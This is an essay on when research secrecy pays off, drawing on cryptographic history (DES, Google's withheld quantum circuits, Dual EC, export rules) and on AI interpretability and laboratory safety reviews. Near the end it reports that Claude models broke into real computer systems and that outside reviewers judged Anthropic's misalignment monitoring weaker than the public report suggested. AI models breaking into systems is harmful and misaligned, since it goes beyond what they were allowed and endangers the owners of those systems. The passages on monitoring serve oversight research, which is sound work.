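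Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Suppose a cipher mixes a key k into two messages a and b, and write ⊕ for a comparison that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two messages differ after the key is mixed in, even without knowing the key. The cipher then passes the bits through lookup tables which, for a given input difference, produce some output differences more often than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use this bias to work out parts of the key.

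The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to resist it. IBM kept the attack secret after talking to the NSA, which apparently knew about it already. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990 and found that DES withstood it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed that the designers had known about it. If the NSA did know first, it was no longer alone by 1974, and both organisations then kept the secret for about sixteen years.

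This secret may have lasted longer because outsiders had little reason to look for it. Anyone who ran a large computer network could see that distributing keys was a problem, while only the small group that knew the attack could tell that a general way of breaking such ciphers existed. The tables in DES were public and their strength was a clue, but mainly to someone who already suspected the attack.

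### Google's hidden circuits

In 2026 Google published the resources needed for an attack on widely used cryptography but withheld the method. Because Google announced that the method existed, anyone could see how long others took to find it.

Elliptic curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which adding two points on a curve gives a third. A private key is a large number k, and the matching public key is the point you get by adding together k copies of a fixed starting point. Shortcuts make this quick, but designers assume that no ordinary computer can work out k from the public key in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer find k.

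Nobody has built a machine large enough to run the attack, so researchers estimate the size it would need to be. They count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive operation that flips one bit only if two others are both 1. An attack with fewer qubits can run on a smaller machine, and one with fewer gates finishes sooner.

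Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a much more efficient circuit (sequence of gates) for adding two points, the step that uses most of the attack's computing resources. He had published similar improvements before and meant to publish this one. But in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The compromise was to publish how much computing the attack would need, with a proof that the circuits existed, and keep the circuits secret.

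On 31 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, which reported two versions of the attack. One used at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for a fast attack needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could recover a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to redirect a payment in progress.

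Babbush and colleagues kept the detailed design secret because it could help attackers. They published the computing resources the attack would need because people who overestimated its difficulty might put off moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that quantum computers are not known to break. In ordinary software, researchers often keep a flaw secret for a few months while the developer fixes it. Babbush and colleagues argued that a longer delay was justified because elliptic curves are so hard to replace. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had also consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

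Google's proof was zero-knowledge, like the one that lets a bank card show it holds a secret number without revealing it. Google wrote a program that takes a hidden circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and checks that it adds points correctly on 9,024 random inputs. Other software then produced a proof that the program had run to completion without error. Google generated the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard to choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing every test (0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00012), but it would still be good enough for an attack.

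The proof revealed two facts about the design: it ran an ordinary reversible circuit on quantum data, and it handled the key in blocks of several bits. Google thought neither fact would surprise anyone, because recent designs had done both.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed better than Google's on every measure. It had 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations against Google's 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof.

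No such quantum circuit exists. Keegan Ryan, who forged the proof, had found two flaws in the checking program. The program did not check that each operation in the hidden file had a valid code, so Ryan supplied invalid codes that made it carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the instruction that counted it. The program also let him name the same qubit as both input and output of a gate, which resets the qubit to zero. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because every gate in it has to be reversible. Without the invalid codes, the program would have counted about 6 million Toffoli gates.

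Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims remained valid. But for those two weeks, someone with no new result could have convinced people that the attack needed far fewer resources than it does, and perhaps caused a panic among cryptocurrency owners. Ryan was able to find the flaws because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. A company that wants outsiders to trust a proof about a hidden finding therefore has to let them inspect the software behind the proof.

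### Others match the circuits, then beat them

On 1 June 2026, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria posted circuits that use nearly the same numbers of qubits and gates as Google's, with the complete design and code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) takes its main idea from an earlier paper by members of Google's group. Adding points requires division, which these circuits do with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The usual approach keeps two pairs of large numbers in memory at once. The new approach works through the first pair, records each step in a compact list, and then replays the list on the second pair, which saves both qubits and gates.

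Gidney had written that Google's paper was leading directly to a public contest to improve the same circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes such a contest, in which more than 100 people and their AI agents submitted circuits to an automatic checker. Everyone could see and build on the best entry so far. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and Google's. By 26 July the best entry had halved Google's figure for the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. The contest set a slightly easier task, because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, but a version of the winning circuit adapted for the full attack still used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

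| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.69 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.10 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.86 |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 |

The full attack uses the circuit 28 times, with some table lookups in between, so 2.10 million gates per addition become about 64 million.

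Other people were already working on the problem when Google announced its result. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues that appeared days later, too soon to have been a response. By July, their *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) had reduced the attack to 835 qubits, though it needed about 2 billion Toffoli gates.

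Less than four months after the announcement, the public designs were better than the secret ones. The delay probably prevented no attacks, since nobody had a machine that could run any of these circuits. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until such machines were close or people had replaced their cryptography. Google's deadline for replacing its cryptography is 2029.

### Why Gidney expected the secret to fail

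Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," he wrote, because designers build elliptic curve circuits from the same adders and multipliers as other quantum circuits. Four months before the announcement, his team had published a better way to multiply while working on an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who read that paper and thought about elliptic curves could work out the rest, as Schrottenloher did. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to withhold the multiplication paper too, and perhaps the work it was based on.

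Gidney gave three more reasons, which he thought would apply even to a secret whose ingredients were not already public. First, announcing a solution but refusing to share it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, a solution is easier to find once people know it exists. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details.

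Gidney concluded that such proofs have negligible benefits and many drawbacks. He wrote, "We should just publish openly," two months after his colleagues had urged other teams to copy the method.

The last three reasons apply only if a company announces that it has a secret. Gidney's timeline fits this, since his method stayed private for about ten months while Google was silent and for two months after the announcement. One case can't show how much the announcement mattered, especially since the multiplication paper came out during the silent months. Silence was a poor option for Google because it wanted to warn people. A laboratory with a more efficient architecture has nobody to warn, so it loses less by keeping quiet. It may still reveal that the secret exists if it releases a model that is noticeably cheaper to run than anyone expected.

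### How often people find the same software flaw

Single cases aren't enough to estimate the rate at which others discover what is kept secret. The best data come from software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Intelligence agencies keep some of these flaws secret to spy on people, and they have long argued with their critics about how soon others find the same ones.

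*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to a program's developers. It covered 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported again by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
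| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

These are the corrected figures. The first version gave 15 to 20% a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Some of the duplicates turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing system, or several reports from one person. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged mistakes in the paper the same month, in *What You See Is What You Get*.

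The method also misses real rediscoveries. It counts a second report only if it arrives before the developer publishes a fix, since nobody has a reason to send one afterwards. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. The records were also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

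In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that attack flaws for which no fix is available. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had obtained the data, which covered 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over all fourteen years it was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after somebody found the flaw.

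The two teams measured different things. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that somebody reported, many of which are easy to find. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could use in attacks, and they may have looked in different places with different tools. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often a secret flaw became public, which is not quite the critics' main concern. RAND's data would not show whether a foreign intelligence service had found the same flaw and used it quietly.

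RAND's results may also be closer to the other study's than the headline figures are. If exploits died at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% died each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.13), more than twice the 5.76%. A quarter of the exploits died within a year and a half, which implies an even higher rate at first. The 5.76% is a median over separate one-year intervals, and the rates varied widely between them, which may explain part of the difference. An exploit could also die for reasons other than rediscovery, for example because its finder published it.

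### When AI systems do the searching

All of those figures describe people, who do a shrinking share of the searching. Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel, wrote that its security list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying the maintainers now see duplicate reports every day, which "never happened before". The kernel's new documentation says that researchers who use AI often find the same bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

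Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). The project now treats these bugs as public from the start, so researchers send them straight to the responsible maintainer instead of the private security list.

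Experiments help explain the duplicates. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents built on ten models to find bugs in old versions of 20 software projects, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next eighteen months. No agent found more than 21% of those bugs, but most of the agents' other reports were also of real bugs. The agents mostly found the same bugs. For a typical type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' list. When all nine runs of that model found a bug on the list, another model had an 87% chance of finding it, compared with 5% when none did.

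AI agents also miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on changes that had introduced security flaws. The best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses were independent, three such agents together would miss about one flaw in 64 (0.25³), but the top three together missed about one in ten. All eight missed the same 23 flaws.

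So a finding that a widely available model can produce from an ordinary prompt may stay private for only days, while one that all current models miss could stay private much longer. That secrecy may still end suddenly, because when a company releases a better model, everyone who uses it can start finding the same things at about the same time. In the same tests, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed and missed only four that the predecessor had found.

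This evidence is about bugs, which an agent can often confirm by running the program. Ideas about neural networks take longer to check because someone has to train a model. Even so, a laboratory whose AI agents find a more efficient architecture should ask whether a competitor's agents would find it if given a similar prompt.

### A model of the private period

A simple formula shows how much these rates matter. Assume that the chance of rediscovery in any short time is constant, at a rate of r per year. The probability that a finding is still private after t years is

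P(t) = e^(−rt)

Now choose a horizon T, the point after which secrecy no longer matters. It might be the date on which everyone will have replaced the vulnerable cipher, or the date on which the laboratory plans to publish anyway. The expected private period up to that horizon is the area under the curve from 0 to T:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A yearly chance of rediscovery p corresponds to a rate of r = −ln(1 − p), so 20% a year gives r ≈ 0.223. For a horizon of two years, the results are:

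| Assumption | r | Chance still private after two years | Expected private period within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% chance of rediscovery a year | 0.062 | 88% | 22.6 months |
| 20% chance a year | 0.223 | 64% | 19.4 months |
| Rediscovery after one year on average | 1 | 14% | 10.4 months |
| Rediscovery after two months on average | 6 | 0.0006% | 2.0 months |

The two vulnerability studies disagreed about the rate of rediscovery, but over two years their rates differ by only about three months of secrecy, so they lead to nearly the same decision. The difference between a secret that lasts for months and one that lasts for years is much larger, and a laboratory that can tell which kind it has doesn't need a precise rate.

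The value of secrecy also depends on the size of the gain. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 20% saving in computing power is equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress. Keeping it secret would leave other developers that far behind only until they found it themselves. If that took two months on average, the benefit seems too small to justify restricting what researchers can discuss with their colleagues. A tenfold saving would put others about two years behind, so it could be worth keeping private even briefly.

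In practice the rate r grows with the number of people searching. If n people search independently and each would find the answer at a rate of λ per year, then r = nλ. If publicity multiplies the number of searchers by a hundred, as Gidney thought possible, the average time a secret lasts falls from fifty years to six months. A hint raises λ for everyone. Adding AI agents that all run the same model raises r less than in proportion to their number, because they tend to find and miss the same things.

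Some secrets are also harder to find than others, so people find the easy ones early and the rest last longer. In the Android data, 13.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month. If that rate had held, 83% would have had one within a year (1 − 0.861¹²), but only 21.9% did. The researchers stopped counting once a fix came out, which explains part of the gap. Still, a team whose finding has stayed private for a year has some reason to think it was hard to find, unless a rival found it and also kept quiet.

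A worse problem with the historical cases is that people only hear about secrets that ended. The public knows about differential cryptanalysis because two academics found it. If the NSA discovered something else in 1974 that nobody has found since, including it would raise the average time to rediscovery, but only the NSA could include it. RAND's data are better in this respect because more than half of the exploits in them were still secret when the study stopped collecting data in 2016. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a list of unpublished findings about neural networks.

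### AI methods that others found again

A few cases show what happened to AI methods that companies withheld. Outsiders had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses. A more informative case is the training of reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but it did not publish the training method and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

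In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper on its training. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, so the work may not have been entirely independent. The four months count only from the announcement of o1, but Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project that many people took for its forerunner. This suggests that the ideas stayed private for more than a year in total, and that most of that time passed before OpenAI announced anything, as with Google's circuits.

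The history of attention sinks is a closer comparison for interpretability, although nobody tried to hide them. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort posted their work on idle attention heads in June 2023. In the last days of September, Xiao and colleagues posted their paper on attention sinks in language models, and a separate team led by Timothée Darcet posted a closely related finding that image models were storing information in patches of plain background. The three groups were trying to make models more efficient, handle long texts and clean up image features, respectively, yet they found much the same mechanism within about fourteen weeks, although the later teams may have learned something from the earlier work.

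If the first team had kept its discovery of the idle heads secret, it would probably have been the only one with the explanation for about three months. The redesign took longer to spread. The Qwen team's paper on gates came two years after Bondarenko's, although the idea was public all that time and any laboratory could have tested it at scale.

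## What secrecy costs a research field

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis almost entirely secret for about sixteen years. To do so, they had to leave the design of DES unexplained, and many cryptographers suspected that they were hiding something worse.

### Suspicion of DES

When the government proposed the DES cipher as a standard in 1975, critics objected to its short key and to its lookup tables, which came without any explanation. The NSA had been involved in the design, and people could suspect that it had built a shortcut into the tables for its own use. The 56-bit key allowed about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million, with a million chips each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about twenty hours.

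The critics were wrong about the tables, which protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, but they were right that the key was too short. In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein quotes an internal NSA history that describes how the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and then settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so losing 8 bits made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

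IBM and the NSA both publicly denied that the agency had interfered. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's design team, said in 1978 that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". In 1979 Inman called the claim that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Bernstein calls the episode sabotage, but he is a cryptographer who took the government to court over its export rules, and the history he quotes is less definite, raising the question of whether a standard could be strong against everything except a very expensive attack. Still, Inman's denial is hard to reconcile with the NSA's bargaining for a shorter key.

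Outsiders could not tell which change had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it, because the same people gave the same assurances about both. Suspicion of the tables lasted until the attack became public in the early 1990s.

Distrust of the NSA also affected later ciphers. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization declined to add two NSA designs, Simon and Speck, to its standard for small devices after delegates from several US allies objected. Nobody had published a practical attack on either cipher. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the successor to DES through an open contest in which fifteen teams explained their designs and tried to break one another's. Two Belgians won, and few people suspect a trapdoor in their cipher.

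AI companies now ask for similar trust when they publish conclusions but withhold the evidence. In August 2026 the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low. But the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

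METR spent eleven weeks examining unreleased data at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the details commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

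These redactions were about the speed of research, and none is known to cover an interpretability finding. But the team with the idle attention heads would face the same problem if its company announced that it had found and fixed the cause of the deleted files but could not explain how. Customers would have to decide whether to believe the company, and they would be harder to persuade if it had worded earlier statements too carefully.

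### What GCHQ did with public-key cryptography

GCHQ had the main methods of public-key cryptography years before anyone else and made little use of them. The computers of the early 1970s were slow, and Ralph Benjamin, then the agency's chief scientist, saw the idea mainly as a way for the military to share keys quickly.

GCHQ's mathematicians also seem to have missed the digital signature, which Diffie and Hellman described in their first paper on the subject. In RSA, the owner of a private key d signs a message m by computing s, the remainder when m^d is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature with the public key e, because dividing s^e by n leaves the remainder m. For example, with n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, the signature on the message 4 is 16, and 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. With realistic numbers, only the owner of d can easily produce the signature. Web browsers use such signatures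 to confirm that a site belongs to a shop or a bank before they send it a card number. Netscape built this into its browser in the mid-1990s, and online commerce came to depend on it.

GCHQ's secrecy probably did the public little harm, because outsiders found the same methods within a few years and there were no online shops to protect in 1973. If outsiders had not found them before GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997, the harm could have been enormous. The episode suggests that a closed group tends to find the uses it is already looking for.

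An interpretability team inside an AI company will build tools for its own problems. It may want a tool to detect whether its model is deceiving people. A hospital might want to use the same tool to find out whether a diagnostic model relies on the scan or on the label of the machine that took it, and a security firm might want to search a freely available model for a hidden instruction. Neither can try this if the team keeps the tool secret. TransformerLens, a free software library that Nanda started for studying the insides of language models, became a common starting point for this research partly because people with different problems kept adding support for more models.

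Newcomers need published work even more than established researchers do. A student can train the small clock-arithmetic network on an ordinary computer, repeat the analysis and see where the result differs from the paper. This teaches how easy it is to fool oneself, which is hard to learn from a summary. Academics also choose their subjects partly on evidence that progress is possible, and a field that keeps its successes private appears to be making little progress. Private workshops could train some people, but the organisers would have to pick them before seeing what they can do.

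### Export rules that weakened the web

Until the end of the 1990s, the American government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Software sold abroad could generally use only 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit RSA keys. These rules restricted products more than ideas, but the effect was similar to a laboratory releasing a weak version of its tool and keeping the strong one. A DES key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the 40-bit key to a Netscape session in eight days, using spare time on other people's computers.

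The export rules also applied to publication. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a short program that turns a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint. The government let people export hash functions freely, so Snuffle showed a way around the limits on exporting ciphers. Officials told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the program, and he sued in 1995. A federal court ruled that software is speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional censorship, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999.

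Bernstein calls the result a second defeat for the NSA, but the lawsuit left no binding decision from a higher court. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The lawsuit probably helped to end the restrictions, though companies that were losing foreign sales had also pressed for the change.

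The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules because programmers had written browsers and servers to support both the domestic and the export versions, and many never removed the latter. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone on the network changes a browser's request for a strong connection into a request for the export version. The server then sends a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The researchers could factor the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, and many servers reused the same key until they were restarted. More than a third of the secure sites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website, would offer such a key.

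Logjam, which followed in May, attacked Diffie and Hellman's method in a similar way. In that method, the two sides use a shared prime number, and an eavesdropper has to solve a hard problem that depends on it. Nearly all the work of solving it depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Bernstein lists the fact that breaking one target makes the next much easier among the weaknesses of a signature standard the government proposed in 1991.

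By 2015 the export limits had been gone for fifteen years, and the people at risk included Americans, whom the limits were never meant to affect.

Suppose an AI laboratory keeps its best lens private and releases an older one that gives noisier readings. Auditors write their procedures around the older lens, and a regulator puts it into a standard. When the laboratory publishes the better lens two years later, the procedures and the standard are still based on the old one. Similarly, if the team that diagnosed the idle attention heads kept its diagnosis private, other developers would go on releasing models with the fault, and a gate is hard to add to a model after training.

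No one has documented a case like this in AI. If one occurs, it may not be as serious as FREAK, because companies replace language models within months, while internet protocols last for decades. Standards and audit procedures change more slowly than models, so a weakness seems more likely to persist in them.

### Flaws in Skipjack and Dual EC

In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the key. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts, including Tuchman, examine the cipher.

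The experts reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. Its key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES's, and they assumed that the price of computing would halve every eighteen months. Searching all of Skipjack's keys would therefore cost as much in 36 years as searching all of DES's keys cost at the time (24 × 1.5 = 36).

The reviewers' first report on the Clipper chip covered the cipher, but the flaw was in the system that gave officials access to the key. Each chip sent a block of data containing the key in a form that officials could read, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that this check was too short, since a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Using a prototype card that the NSA had supplied for testing, he could find a false block that passed in about 42 minutes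 on average. With such a block, a user could have the NSA's strong encryption without giving officials the key.

The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the message. They did not break the full cipher, so the five experts' conclusion has held up, but the safety margin was much smaller than a reader of their report would have expected.

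Dual EC was a public algorithm with a secret behind it. It was one of several methods in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which computers need for making keys. The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, each step takes a secret number s and computes

s′ = x(sP)
output = x(s′Q), without its first 16 bits

Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can undo this. They try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point s′Q, then multiply it by d. Since d(s′Q) = s′P, this gives them the generator's next secret number and all its later output. People who don't know d can't do this, and they can't tell whether whoever chose the points knows d.

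Bernstein's timeline dates the draft standard to December 2005. By March 2006 outside researchers had shown that Dual EC's output was not properly random, but NIST published the final version in June anyway. In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that the algorithm's points could hide a back door. NIST nevertheless approved 73 products containing Dual EC from 2008 to 2013. Reporters then found evidence in documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC its default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014.

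In 2012 an intruder also took advantage of the design, changing the point Q in Juniper Networks firewalls so that anyone who knew the number behind the new point could read the traffic. Juniper disclosed the change in December 2015.

Because Dual EC was public, cryptographers were able to find its flaw and publish it, but users and officials did not act on their work, and the flaw was not removed for six years. With Clipper, one outsider with a test card took months to find a fault that could have undermined the whole scheme.

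### Interpretability results under outside testing

Mistakes are easier to miss in interpretability than in most engineering because a wrong explanation of a network can look convincing. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns in particular can be misleading. If a team suspects that its model forgets instructions because its attention heads put nearly all their weight on the first word, it would need to change the heads and check whether the forgetting stops.

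The sparse autoencoder is the best recent example of the need for testing. It is a common form of the second model that researchers train to separate a network's mixed responses. It rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and people or other models then label each feature. Anthropic's early results in 2023 and 2024 included features that seemed to correspond to recognisable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Many researchers hoped the features were the concepts the network itself used.

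Several groups tested this hope in 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and found that large ones shared only about 30% of their features. A group at the University of Bristol trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. Potts and colleagues found that asking a model to behave in a certain way steered it better than adjusting its features. Google DeepMind's team tried to use the features to detect harmful requests, found that much simpler detectors worked better, and announced that it would put less effort into autoencoders.

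*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2026 by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, reported even worse results. In artificial data with known true features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features, although they reproduced most of the variation in the data. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

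Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, and none of these studies shows that every labelled feature is meaningless. But researchers learned within about two years that this popular method had serious limits, because it was public and they could try it on models that anyone could download. If companies had developed autoencoders privately, each would have had to discover the limits by itself, and some might have built safety monitors using autoencoders before they did.

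### Checks on laboratories' safety claims

Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a company's unreleased model, as they could on a public one, so they depend on whatever the company lets somebody see.

METR's 2026 reviews show some of what such checks can find. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

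A more important discrepancy emerged in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). These METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against people's intentions. They had read the internal version of the August report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. The examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

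They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic has begun to base its monitors on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. If the models become more capable, the company's case that the risk is low will depend more on how well those monitors work.

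The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal report but not the underlying data, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Preparing for a review can reveal a mistake before the reviewers see anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

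### What short delays and trusted reviewers can recover

Supporters of withholding can reply that many of these losses come from keeping secrets indefinitely. A student loses little if a laboratory holds back a redesign for six months. The makers of DES could have explained the lookup tables as soon as the attack became public. They could also have defended the key length openly from the start, since that would not have revealed any attack.

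A short delay is more harmful when a company relies on the hidden result to justify releasing a model. If the model is in use for eight months and outsiders can't test its monitor for the first six, they will find any fault too late to help most of its users. The team with the idle attention heads could justifiably withhold its redesign for six months, but if its company cites the alarm as a reason to let the model delete files unsupervised, someone outside the company should test the alarm first.

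Companies can also show evidence to a few outsiders without publishing it. For an earlier review, METR received a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report that included five passages omitted from the public version. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, and thinks they should not own shares in the company they assess.

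A few reviewers chosen by a company can make up for their small number with better access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 ordinary readers has a 1% chance of noticing a certain error, and each of five reviewers with full access has a 30% chance. If everyone works independently, the readers have an 87% chance of catching the error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and the reviewers have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). But five people chosen by one company are unlikely to be fully independent. They may also look only where they are asked to, as the Skipjack panel did in its first report, and they don't train students or find new uses for a tool.

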